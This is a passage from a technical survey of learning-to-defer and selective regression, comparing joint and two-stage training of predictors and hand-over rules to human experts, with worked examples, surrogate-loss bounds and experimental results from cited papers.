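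The gradient condition can show that a better model exists, but not how much better it is. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives limits on the difference for yes-or-no decisions. It measures the flexibility of a class of models or rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Let d be the VC dimension for the model and r for the hand-over rule. For any classes of these sizes, there are data and a person for which training on all cases first gives an error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher than joint training. For a suitable choice of classes, the difference is never more than r/d. With d = 99 and r = 11, the worst case under the best choice of classes is between 1 and about 11 percentage points, and it shrinks as the model becomes more flexible relative to the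 rule. The paper adds that a very flexible model may still need people to reach the lowest error, but training it may not require knowing how those people perform.

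## 2023–2024: the case for training on all the data

Charusaie and colleagues put a limit on the gain from joint training, and this limit shrinks as the model becomes more flexible. Li and colleagues show that in regression, joint training has nothing to gain if the model class contains the conditional mean, a condition called weak realizability. It is weak because the true values may still scatter around that mean, so no model in the class has to predict every case exactly. Li and colleagues advise no-rejection learning, which means fitting the model as if it would handle every case and choosing the hand-over rule afterwards.

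### Why the split does not change the target

The proof takes any hand-over rule π(x), good or bad, and looks at all the cases that share one x.

- If π(x) = 1, a person predicts these cases, so m(x) has no effect on the team's loss.
- If π(x) = 0, the expected loss is (m(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x), which is lowest when m(x) equals the conditional mean μ(x).

The conditional mean is therefore a best prediction at every x, whatever rule decides which cases people take over. If the model class includes the conditional mean, then that one model is best for every possible split of cases between the model and people.

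Li and colleagues assume a fixed cost, but the argument also works for a human error that varies from case to case. The team's expected loss at x is then

(1 − π(x)) · [ (m(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x) ] + π(x) · E[ c(x, y) | x ]

The last term does not contain m(x), so how well specialists do on each photograph affects which ones they should take, but not what the model should predict for the rest. A budget doesn't change what the model should predict either, because it restricts only π(x).

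In the example with the values 10, 11, 12 and 31, suppose a feature marks the fourth case, so the model can output one number for that case and another for the rest. The table gives the total squared error, with a human error of 1.

| Model | Keeps all four | Person takes the 31 | Person takes the 31, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 302 | 78 | 3 |
| Separate output for the marked case | 2 | 3 | 3 |

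With the extra feature, retraining doesn't improve the model, because it outputs 11 for the unmarked cases either way. Handing over also stops being worthwhile, because the model now predicts the 31 exactly, while the person would have an error of 1.

A model fitted to a finite sample only approximates the conditional mean. Li and colleagues show that, for any rule, its shortfall on the kept cases is at most its shortfall on all cases:

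E[ (1 − π(x)) · (m(x) − μ(x))² ] ≤ E[ (m(x) − μ(x))² ]

If the right-hand side goes to zero as the amount of data grows, the team's loss approaches the best possible loss for that rule. Statisticians call a method with this property *consistent*.

### What the extra cases are worth

Consistency doesn't determine which method does better with 400 images. Training on only the kept cases is also consistent under weak realizability, provided that the rule depends only on x. The choice then depends on how much training on the handed-over cases can improve the model's predictions for the kept ones.

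Statisticians have studied this question as *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs differs between training and use but the relation between x and y stays the same. A hand-over rule creates such a shift because the model learns from all cases but predicts only some of them. The usual remedy is to weight each training case by the ratio of its x's frequency in use to its frequency in training. Here the weight is zero for handed-over cases and equal for all others, so weighting means training only on the kept cases.

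Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that weighting is unnecessary if the model class contains the true distribution of y at each x. Under some technical conditions, the unweighted maximum-likelihood fit is then the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, weighting can be better. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that without weights, a misspecified model can be far from the best one for the cases it will be used on.

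Training on the cases people will take over can reduce the model's error on the cases it keeps. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and people take the cases where x is below −0.5 or above 0.5. With n training cases, Ge and colleagues' formula gives an average excess error on the kept cases of about 1.25σ²/n for a line fitted to all n. Fitting the line only to the kept cases raises this to about 4σ²/n. The outer cases help because they make the estimate of the slope more precise, even though the model will never have to predict cases like them.

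But good hand-over rules tend to give people the noisiest cases, and including these can make an ordinary least-squares fit less accurate. Suppose all cases have the same conditional mean, half of them have a variance of 1, and people take the other half, which have a variance of 100. Averaging all n values estimates the mean with an expected squared error of 50.5/n, while averaging only the kept half gives 2/n. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues, because plain least squares is not the maximum-likelihood fit when the noise is unequal. Weighting each case by the inverse of its variance uses all the data and gives 1.98/n.

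Training on all cases also has a practical advantage, which Charusaie and colleagues analyse for classification. Joint training needs a human prediction for every case, while a model trained on its own needs only the true values. If a clinic has 10,000 photographs with true grades but specialists' predictions for only 400, joint training can use only those 400. Two-stage training can fit the model on the other 9,600 and the hand-over rule on the 400. When the class of models contains the best classifier, the part of their upper limit on the error that comes from fitting the model is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so 24 times as many cases make it about five times smaller. The part from fitting the hand-over rule does not shrink, because the rule still depends on the 400.

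### How joint training gets stuck

Li and colleagues' second argument is that, during the search for a good model, the hand-over rule can give people a case that the model would have learned with a little more training. The rule uses only the model's expected error, which is the sum of the squared *bias*, (m(x) − μ(x))², and the variance, and training can remove only the bias.

The earlier set has 80 sharp and 20 blurred photographs, with a penalty of 1 for each hand-over. The conditional mean is 1.5 for the sharp photographs and 2.5 for the blurred ones. Suppose that early in training the model outputs 3.5 for the sharp photographs and already outputs the correct 2.5 for the blurred ones.

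| Photographs | Output | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error now | Expected error once trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Blurred | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Both errors are above 1, so the rule hands every case to people, for a total loss of 100. The best policy has the model keep the sharp photographs, for a total loss of 40. But once people take the sharp photographs, the model no longer learns from them. A small improvement would not help either, because the team's loss is flat between outputs of 2.37 and 3.5, and keeping the sharp photographs lowers it only when the output falls below about 2.37.

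Li and colleagues prove that such traps exist even when the model can be any function, as long as the inputs vary continuously and the price lies between the lowest and highest conditional variance. In one of their constructions, no small change to the model and the rule together lowers the loss. In another, the model and the rule are each the best choice given the other, but a different pair does better. Because they build these traps by hand, the proof does not show how often training gets stuck in one.

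Flat losses do occur in practice. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for a user who follows confident recommendations and solves the other cases alone. When the classifiers began with random parameters, they were unsure about most cases, so the simulated user solved nearly everything and the loss stayed constant throughout training. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by starting from a classifier already trained for accuracy. Okati and colleagues' algorithm also begins by training on every case. With that start, a sufficiently flexible model would output about 1.5 for the sharp photographs before the rule could take them away. The traps are therefore a good reason to train on all cases first, but they do not rule out adjusting the model to the split afterwards.

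### The truncated loss and the error bound

When weak realizability fails, the conditional mean is out of reach. Li and colleagues can still limit how much worse than ideal the team will do. Let R(x) be the model's expected squared error at x. With a price of r and the best rule for this model, each x costs R(x) or r, whichever is smaller. The average is the *truncated loss*:

L̃(m) = E[ min( R(x), r ) ]

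The truncated loss equals the team's loss under the best rule, but it depends only on the model. Minimising it directly would bring back the flat regions, because a case with an error well above r still contributes r when the model changes slightly. Li and colleagues therefore minimise the ordinary squared loss as a surrogate. At each x, the model's error exceeds the unavoidable noise by (m(x) − μ(x))², and capping both the error and the noise at r cannot widen the gap between them. The truncated loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at most E[(m(x) − μ(x))²].

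The rule also has to rely on an estimate R̂(x) of the model's error, handing over a case if the estimate exceeds r. It makes a mistake only when R̂(x) and R(x) fall on opposite sides of r. If the true error is 1.3, the estimate is 0.9 and the price is 1, the model wrongly keeps the case. That costs the team 0.3, which is less than the estimate's own error of 0.4. Adding the two parts gives the bound

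L(π, m) − L* ≤ E[ (m(x) − μ(x))² ] + E[ |R̂(x) − R(x)| ]

where L* is the lowest loss that any model and rule could reach. The first term is the *prediction error* and the second is the *calibration error*. If the clinic also has to estimate the human error, the same reasoning adds a third term for the average error of that estimate.

Li and colleagues compute R̂(x) for a new case as a weighted average of the model's squared errors on cases it did not train on, giving similar cases the most weight. Errors on the training cases would be too small, because the model was fitted to them. To meet a budget, they replace r with a cut-off taken from another sample. With a budget of 10% and 99 sample cases, the cut-off is the 90th smallest estimate, and the model then keeps at least 90% of new cases on average.

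### When the model class is too small

The bound compares the team with the best of all functions, not with the best model in the class. If the class lacks the conditional mean, the prediction error stays above zero however many cases the clinic collects, and reducing the bound may not improve the team. In the four-case example, suppose each case has its own x, the model can still output only one constant, and the price is 1. Summed over the four cases, the prediction error is 302 for an output of 16 and 402 for an output of 11. But with the best rule for each output, the team's loss is 4 for an output of 16 and 3 for an output of 11.

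Li and colleagues adapt an example from Bansal and colleagues to make the same point for classification. The example has 35 points in two classes, a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary, and a person who is always right.

| Boundary | Points correct when it works alone | Hand-overs needed for the team to get 34 right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, trained for accuracy | 24 | 20 |
| Straight, trained for the team | 21 | 15 |

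With the less accurate classifier, the person handles five fewer cases. A straight boundary can fit one region only by fitting another poorly, and the classifier trained for the team has its poor fit in a region that the person will handle. Li and colleagues then replace the straight boundary with a flexible curved one. This removes the tradeoff, and ordinary training finds a classifier that is best for any rule that uses x to decide which cases the person takes.

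Bansal and colleagues' experiments on real data do not show a clear benefit from training a classifier for the team's payoff. In their main setting, a correct decision adds 1 to the payoff, a mistake subtracts 1, and solving a case alone subtracts 0.5 for the user's effort. On generated data resembling the example, this training lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's payoff. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, it usually raised the expected payoff, which they calculated from the classifier's own probabilities. But the payoff calculated from which decisions were actually right or wrong fell on all four, for both the linear classifier and a neural network.

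Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested more directly whether a larger model class makes joint training less useful. They trained networks of several sizes, both alone and jointly with the rule for consulting a person. The tasks were classifying galaxies, with 10,000 training cases, and detecting cancer in 127 images of lymph nodes. The table gives the average reduction in total loss from joint training, where total loss includes both errors and a penalty for consulting people.

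| Task | Network | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% |

The gain shrinks as the network grows, as expected under weak realizability, but on the galaxy data it did not shrink further when the hidden layer doubled. Part of the gain may come from better choices about when to consult a person, and that part would remain with a larger model. Joint training also changed which errors the networks made. In the lymph node data, a region with about 10% of the images contained over 68% of the human errors. The jointly trained network made no errors there, while the network trained on its own had an error rate of 29%. However, the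 jointly trained network made more errors than the other in a region where people were almost perfect.

Li and colleagues argue that modern neural networks are flexible enough to satisfy weak realizability. Wilder and colleagues point out that limited data often force engineers to choose a smaller model, because a larger one would overfit. Both can be right, because a large network may be able to represent the conditional mean for retinal photographs, but a clinic with only 400 photographs may do better with a model that uses 50 features and a ridge penalty. Training that accounts for which cases people will take over can still improve this smaller model.

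### Tests on eight datasets

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight public regression datasets with 506 to 5,875 cases each. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units.

In the budget tests, they compared four networks. Two were versions of SelectiveNet, which learns which cases to keep while it learns to predict. The standard version gives half the weight to its loss on all cases, and the second version trains only on the cases it expects to keep. The other two networks first trained on all cases. They then added SelectiveNet's output layers to one and a layer that predicts the model's error to the other. The table gives the average squared error on kept cases at a budget of 30%, with the lowest in bold.

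| Dataset | SelectiveNet, standard | SelectiveNet, kept cases only | All cases first, then SelectiveNet's output layers | All cases first, then predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (strength) | 45.16 | 66.04 | 35.92 | **33.35** |
| Parkinsons (symptom scores) | 12.13 | 11.72 | 13.56 | **6.94** |
| Airfoil (wing noise) | **4.85** | 4.98 | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| Energy (building efficiency) | **1.19** | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.25 |

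Training on all cases gave clearly lower error on Parkinsons and higher error on Airfoil. The difference on Energy was much smaller than the variation between runs. On Concrete, SelectiveNet's error varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.88. Results on the other four datasets were also mixed. A network trained on all cases had the lowest errors on wine quality and forest fires, but it handed over about 40% of the cases instead of 30%.

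The errors in the table also depend heavily on the hand-over stage. On Parkinsons, the two networks trained on all cases had errors of 13.56 and 6.94. The one with the higher error was not trained purely on all cases, because its last layer was retrained to predict on the cases the network would keep. Comparing it with the SelectiveNet trained only on kept cases comes closest to isolating the effect of training the earlier layers on every case. In that comparison, training first on all cases lowered the error on five of the eight datasets and raised it on three.

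Li and colleagues conclude that SelectiveNet works well because of its architecture and because the rule uses the network's internal features, not because of joint training. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it.

The results look more one-sided in the tests with a fixed penalty for each case handed over. Li and colleagues tried four penalties on each dataset, and a network trained on all cases with their weighted-average rule had the lowest loss in all 32 comparisons. The rule again accounts for much of the result. On the Boston housing data with a penalty of 2, the network with this rule had a loss of 1.43. A network trained on all cases but using a linear prediction of its error had a loss of 3.74, worse than the 2.00 from handing over every case.

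The method by Okati and colleagues handed over every test case at every penalty tested, so its loss always equalled the penalty for handing over a case. The method was designed for a budget, and Li and colleagues had adapted it to a fixed penalty by dropping training cases whose squared error exceeded the penalty, while keeping at least 32 cases per batch. The penalties were low, so the method may have had too little data to learn from, and Li and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the few cases left. They did not also apply the weighted-average rule to a network trained for the split, which would have been a fairer test.

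### When people choose by what the model cannot see

The consistency proof requires the hand-over rule to be a function of x. This is reasonable when software assigns the cases, since its only input is x. But a specialist who chooses cases may have read the patient's notes or examined the patient, while the model receives only the photograph. Li and colleagues do not consider this situation, and a short calculation shows that their result can fail there.

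Suppose 100 cases look identical to the model, but half have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 10. A person who can tell them apart takes 40 of the 50 tens, which leaves the model with 50 zeros and 10 tens.

| Model's prediction | Squared error on a kept 0 | Squared error on a kept 10 | Average over the 60 kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, the average of all 100 cases | 25 | 25 | 25 |
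| 1.67, the average of the kept cases | 2.8 | 69.4 | 13.9 |

The best prediction is now the average of y among cases that have the same x *and* stay with the model. A larger model class would not help, because ordinary training already finds the average of y among all cases with the same x, including those that people take over. Training only on the cases that stay with the model finds the right average, provided that people chose which training cases to take over in the same way as they will choose among new ones.

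This reverses the earlier conclusion about the algorithm by Okati and colleagues. In that example, the algorithm drops the 10% of photographs with a severity of 4, so the model learns to output 0. That output is too low if software assigns new photographs using x alone, but it is correct if a specialist can recognise the photographs with a severity of 4 and takes them.

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study this kind of choice under squared loss. In their model, a person sees some features of a case and a machine receives others. The person decides whether to act or hand the case to the machine by comparing their own expected error with the machine's, given the features they can see. In the worked example, the person sees only the row of the table below, the machine receives only the column, and all 16 cases are equally likely.

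| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average of all rows** | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average without row 3** | 5.33 | 2.67 | 40 | 0 |

In row 3, the person knows the answer is 40 and doesn't need the machine. In the other rows, the person's best guess is 12, with an average squared error of 272, so the machine gets those cases. If the machine outputs the average of all rows, which is the conditional mean given what it sees, the team's average error is 54.5. If it averages only the other rows, the error falls to 5.3. The machine could output any number for any column in both versions, so its model class was not too small in either.

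Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap has no upper limit. If the correct values are 0 and 1 in one row and 0 and N in the other, the best machine for the team specialises in the second row, and the team's error is 1/8 however large N is. With a machine trained on all cases, the team's error grows with the square of N and is about 56 at N = 31.

Finding the best machine is NP-hard in general, but tractable in some special cases. One is when the correct value is the sum of a part that depends on the features the person sees and a part that depends on the features the machine sees, and the two sets of features are independent. A designer can also retrain the machine on the cases people give it, see which cases they give the new version, and repeat. This process always ends, but the resulting machine may be only locally best. In simulations with linear relations and independent features,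 the process came close to the best machine once there were enough features.

A clinic would first need to know whether its specialists use information that the model lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a test. They sort cases into groups within which no model in a chosen class can predict y appreciably better than a constant. If the experts' predictions still correlate with y within a group, they know something that no model in the class can extract from x. In detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays, human judgement could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients. A positive result does not prove that the specialists would use this knowledge to choose their cases, and it may mean only that the model class is too small to extract something the X-ray shows.

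The true values can be harder to obtain than the predictions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with settings where a person's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. According to the paper, methods for deferring to people do not carry over directly to these settings, because nobody can measure how accurate the person or the model is on cases whose outcomes are unknown.

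Economists usually use the Heckman model to correct for samples that people select using unrecorded information. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) explains that the model uses one equation for whether a case enters the sample and another for the case's value, and allows the noise in the two to be correlated. Weighting cases by x cannot make this correction, as the subtitle of *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out. But the correction is meant to recover the average over the whole population. In the example with zeros and tens, that means moving the prediction from 1.67 back to 5, which would suit a clinic about to lose its specialist but would be wrong for one keeping the specialist.

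## 2023–2025: loss functions that train the predictor and the hand-over rule together

Li and colleagues advise leaving the split out of training. Around the same time, other researchers looked for a loss function that could train the predictor and the hand-over rule together by following gradients. The team loss itself is unsuitable because it does not change smoothly with the hand-over rule. The rule is a score s(x), and the model keeps a case if the score is above zero. If a photograph has a score of −0.3, raising the score to −0.2 does not change the loss, because a person still gets the photograph. At zero, the loss switches abruptly from the person's error to the model's. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training cannot use it to adjust the rule.

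Classifiers have the same problem because the number of mistakes also changes in jumps, so engineers minimise an easier loss instead, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the team loss to its minimum, provided the model and the rule can be any functions.

### A penalty in place of the jump

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, treat the hand-over decision as a yes-or-no classification. If each hand-over costs r, their surrogate for one case is

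(m(x) − y)² · Φ(−s(x)) + r · Φ(s(x))

where Φ(u) is a penalty that grows as u falls. The first term penalises a high score in proportion to the model's error, and the second penalises a low score in proportion to the price. Two common penalties are

- the *hinge* penalty, max(0, 1 − u), and
- the *logistic* penalty, log₂(1 + e^(−u)).

With the logistic penalty, the surrogate is lowest at each x when the score is s = ln(r/R), where R is the model's expected error there. This score is above zero exactly when R is below r, so the rule leaves the right cases to the model. In the photograph example, a trained model has expected errors of 0.25 on sharp photographs and 2.25 on blurred ones, so with r = 1 the best scores are 1.39 and −0.81. A clinic could also use the formula to estimate the model's error from the score, then rank photographs by that estimate to decide which to hand over within a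 budget.

### How much the model learns from handed-over cases

The factor Φ(−s(x)) multiplies the model's squared error, so it weights each case in training. With the logistic penalty, a case with a score of 2 has a weight of 3.07, about 17 times the weight of 0.18 for a case with a score of −2, so handed-over cases still influence the model a little. With the hinge penalty, the weight is exactly zero for any score of −1 or below.

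This difference matters for the traps that Li and colleagues describe, in which people take over cases that the model has not yet learned. Suppose again that the model outputs 3.5 for the sharp photographs, where the conditional mean is 1.5, so that its expected error is 4.25. If handing over a case adds a loss of 1, the best hinge score is −1, so the weight is zero and the model stops learning from these photographs. When the score is at its best value, the hinge surrogate equals twice the truncated loss and therefore has the same flat regions.

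With the logistic penalty, the weight is 0.30, and the gradient still moves the output towards 1.5. If the model and the rule can be any functions, this surrogate has no false minimum, because the gradient with respect to m(x) is zero only at the conditional mean. But the weight can become very small, about 0.01 at a score of −5, so training may still nearly stop.

Cheng and colleagues warn that this problem can arise in neural networks when the rule learns faster than the predictor. Their remedy, Slow-Start, trains the predictor alone on all cases for the first 17–40% of training, depending on the dataset. Their joint method therefore starts the way Li and colleagues recommend.

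### A guarantee for unrestricted models

Cheng and colleagues prove that their surrogate leads to the conditional mean and the right hand-over decisions if the penalty is always positive and is a sound choice for ordinary classification. The hinge penalty can be zero, so for it they guarantee the right prediction only on cases the model should keep.

The result about the predictor holds for any fixed hand-over rule. In this idealised setting, joint training therefore produces the same predictor as training on all cases, so the surrogate can help only by leading to a good rule.

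Li and colleagues object that two of the theorems hold only if the model class contains the best predictor and the best rule. The proofs do choose the best prediction separately at each x, which a limited model may be unable to do. In the example with the values 10, 11, 12 and 31, suppose the model can output only one constant, the rule can score each case separately, and a hand-over costs 1. The logistic surrogate is lowest at an output of about 11. With the best scores, the rule then hands over the 10 and the 31, for a total loss of about 3. A model trained on all four values outputs 16, and the rule hands over every case, for a loss of 4. But an output of 11.5 would lower the loss to 2.5, so even exact minimisation of the surrogate does not give the best solution.

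Cheng and colleagues also use the surrogate loss's excess over its minimum, u, to limit the team loss's excess over its own minimum. With the hinge penalty, the team's excess is at most u. With the logistic penalty, the theorem gives the smaller of 2u and 2√((M + C)u), where M and C are upper limits on the model's expected error and the loss for handing over a case. The proof supports only the larger of the two, and the team's excess can exceed the smaller. For example, if the conditional variance is 0.9, the loss for handing over is 1 and the score is exactly 0, the rule hands over a case it should keep, which adds 0.1 to the team loss. The surrogate's excess is below 0.004, so the theorem would limit the team's excess to less than 0.01.

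### Experiments at a fixed price

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with a constant penalty for each hand-over and no human predictions. One dataset has about 16,400 photographs of faces, where the task is to predict age. Another has 2,579 images of breast tissue, each with a pathologist's score from 0 to 1 for how much of it is tumour. The main results use a loss based on absolute error. For each of four datasets, the table gives the average loss, including hand-over penalties, at one setting of the penalty.

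| Dataset | Hand over everything (the price) | Model predicts everything | Joint training | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 0.015 | 0.0168 | 0.0111 | 53% |
| Face ages | 100 | 100.3 | 92.9 | 58% |
| Airfoil (wing noise) | 12 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 40% |
| Concrete (strength) | 30 | 34.4 | 24.2 | 44% |

Joint training did better than both simple policies in all four rows, by 7% on face ages and 19–32% on the others. At more extreme hand-over penalties, there was little room for improvement. With a penalty of 60 on face ages, the method handed over 95% of the photographs and had an average loss of 59.8, compared with 60 for handing over all of them.

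Cheng and colleagues then compared their method with SelectiveNet and with a version of Denis and colleagues' procedure that used neural networks instead of nearest neighbours. They set both to hand over about the same share of cases as theirs. In the main comparison, joint training had the lowest error on kept cases in 14 of 17 settings. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, though SelectiveNet often handed over more cases than its target, which should have made its remaining cases easier. Denis and colleagues' procedure trains its predictor on all cases, but it also chooses different cases to hand over, so again the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training on the predictor.

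An average over all kept cases can also hide a rise in error for one group. Suppose a clinic has 80 photographs from one camera and 20 from another. The table gives the model's average squared error for each camera's photographs.

| | Sharp | Blurred | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camera (60 sharp, 20 blurred) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Second camera (10 sharp, 10 blurred) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

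Handing over the blurred photographs cuts the average error on kept cases from 0.70 to 0.36, but raises the error for the second camera from 0.75 to 1. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, showed that the error for a group can rise in this way as a model predicts fewer cases, and they proposed changes to training to prevent it. The rule has to learn that sharpness goes with a low error for one camera and a high error for the other, so a separate cut-off for each camera would not be enough here.

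### Measured errors and several experts

Cheng and colleagues let the price vary with x but not with y, so their loss has no place for the error an expert actually made on a training case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, add it. For one expert, their surrogate is

c(x, y) · Φ(s(x)) + L(m(x), y) · Φ(−s(x))

where c(x, y) is the expert's error, plus a fee if there is one, and L can be any bounded loss. The weight on the model's loss works as before.

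With several experts, a classifier can treat each expert as an extra class and choose among them all, but a regression model has no list of classes to extend. Mao and colleagues therefore use a separate rule that scores every option (the model and each expert), and the highest-scoring option handles the case. Their surrogate loss penalises each option for having too low a score, with the penalty multiplied by the total cost of all the other options.

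For example, suppose the model's loss on a case is 4, expert A's cost is 1 and expert B's is 2. The multipliers are 3 for the model, 6 for A and 5 for B, so a low score for A is penalized most heavily. If each option not chosen incurs a penalty of 1 before multiplying, the total penalty is 3 + 5 = 8 for choosing A, 9 for choosing B and 11 for choosing the model. Subtracting 7, the sum of the original loss and costs, gives back 1, 2 and 4. Mao and colleagues then replace these all-or-nothing penalties with smooth ones.

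With several experts, training the predictor and the rule together comes closer to training on all cases, a side effect that the paper does not discuss. If there are two experts, each with a cost of 1, and the logistic scores are at their best values, the weight on the model's loss is 3 where the model is perfect, about 1.5 where its expected loss is 4, and never below 1. With a single expert, the weight at an expected loss of 4 would be 0.32, and it would approach zero as the model got worse. With three equal experts, the lowest possible weight is about 60% of the highest.

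### What an H-consistency bound promises

Ordinary consistency concerns a limit that training never quite reaches, and it assumes that the model can be any function. Mao and colleagues prove *H-consistency bounds*, where H stands for the model class in use. Such a bound applies to every model in the class and every distribution of cases, including when training stops early. In simplified form, it is

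team excess + team gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap)

Each excess is the distance from the best loss within the class, and Γ is a known increasing function. When both gaps are zero, a small surrogate excess guarantees a small team excess. For example, if neither the model's loss nor the expert's cost can exceed 1 and training brings the surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum, the team loss is within 0.01 of its minimum with the hinge penalty and within 0.2 with the logistic penalty. The paper's formula for one expert gives 0.07 for the logistic penalty, but its constant is too small by a factor of 2√2. Mao's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), corrects a step in the derivation but repeats the final constant.

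The *minimizability gap* is the difference between the best average loss that one model in the class can reach and the average loss if each x could have its own model from the class. It is zero when the class contains every function. For a limited class it can be large, and the bound then does not rule out the failure in the four-case example. There, no single constant brings the team's total loss below 2.5, but a different constant for each case would bring it to zero. The surrogate's gap is about 3.5 per case. As a result, even when the surrogate is perfectly minimised, the bound allows an average excess loss of more than 50, while the actual excess is about 0.12.

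The gap can remain even when some model and rule in the chosen classes would make no errors. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore study a separate property for classification, *realizable H-consistency*, which requires that minimizing the surrogate yield such an error-free pair whenever one exists. For regression with one expert, the logistic surrogate has this property if the rule's scores can be scaled up freely. This is because the surrogate is never below the team loss, and multiplying an error-free rule's scores by a large enough number brings the surrogate arbitrarily close to zero. The argument does not extend to several experts, because some of their penalties remain even when the rule sends every case to the right place. With noisy data, an error-free pair rarely exists in regression.

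### One stage or two

Mao and colleagues use their surrogate for *one-stage* training, which fits the predictor and the rule together, and for *two-stage* training, where the surrogate trains only the rule because the predictor has already been fitted to all the cases. Two-stage training suits a company that already has a model and cannot afford to retrain it. The bound for two-stage training adds the predictor's excess loss over all cases to a term for the rule, much as the bound by Li and colleagues adds a prediction error to a calibration error.

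The experiments used three public datasets, with three random splits of each. Neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers served as the experts in place of people, and the predictor and the hand-over rule were both linear. The table gives the average squared error of the whole system when there is no penalty for consulting an expert.

| Dataset | Linear model alone | One expert, one-stage | One expert, two-stage | Three experts, one-stage | Three experts, two-stage |
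|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 | 18.98 | 18.64 | 8.53 | 8.81 |
| Housing | 22.72 | 14.85 | 16.26 | 12.43 | 12.02 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | 104.38 | 114.73 | 37.83 | 36.75 |

Mao and colleagues also tested two experts, and repeated every test with fees of 4, 8 and 12 for the three experts. One-stage training had the lower error in 14 of the 18 comparisons, though usually by less than the variation between splits. The reported errors leave out the fees, so in the half of the comparisons with fees, they do not measure the total of error and fees that training was meant to reduce.

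Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage of one-stage training to errors that accumulate in two-stage training. Another possible reason is that a linear model is too simple for these datasets, so it can help to train the model for the cases it will keep. The largest difference, on Concrete with one expert, fits this explanation, because the surrogate gives handed-over cases the least weight when there is only one expert. But the two methods also learn different hand-over rules, and the experiments do not separate the effect of those rules from the effect of training the model for the cases it keeps.

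Details in the thesis make the Housing results less informative about the predictor. In the two-stage tests without fees, the rule handed over 91% of cases with one expert, 93% with two and 99% with three. With three experts, the linear model predicted only about one case in a hundred, so its training could hardly matter. Most of the improvement came from having a better network available. The best expert had an error of 12.72 when it predicted every case, compared with 12.02 for the whole system and 22.72 for the linear model.

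A human expert could have information about a case that these networks lack, since they receive the same x as the linear model. A company can also run all three networks on every training case at little cost, whereas a clinic would have to pay three specialists to read every photograph. Mao suggests using such methods with language models, where a small model would answer easy requests and pass the rest to larger or more specialised models.

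Montreuil and colleagues (2025) extended two-stage training to problems that need both a category and a number for each case, such as identifying an object in a photograph and locating it. The loss has to put a wrong category and a squared distance on one scale. Measuring the distance in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the squared distance by 100, so a change of units can alter which cases the model hands over unless the designer adjusts the scale.

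## 2021–2026: human error that is unknown, changes or can be corrected

The greedy algorithm, the gradient method and the loss functions of Mao and colleagues all need the expert's error on every training case. A clinic would have to estimate that error from a few readings per photograph and assume that its specialists will be as accurate next year, or at the end of a long shift, as they were when they made those readings. Since 2021, researchers have relaxed parts of this assumption, and some have questioned whether the person's answer should be the final prediction.

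### Estimating human error from a few readings

Okati and colleagues showed that estimating human error from people's average prediction is biased wherever people disagree. If the true value is 10 and two experts predict 8 and 12, this method gives a squared error of 0 instead of 4. It would therefore hand people a case that a model with a squared error of 1 should keep.

To find the size of this bias, let h be the person's prediction and μₕ(x) its average at x. If the predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the true value, then

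E[ (h − y)² | x ] = E[ (μₕ(x) − y)² | x ] + Var(h | x)

The shortcut leaves out the last term, which is largest where experts disagree most. When a case has several readings, Okati and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging the squared errors of the readings. A single reading also gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. For example, an expert who is right nine times in ten and otherwise misses by 2 has an expected squared error of 0.4, but the squared error of any one reading is either 0 or 4.

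The error of an average is the right figure only if the clinic averages several readings before reporting a score. If two readers each independently say 8 or 12 with equal probability, their average has an expected squared error of 2, which is half the error of one reader but takes twice the specialist time.

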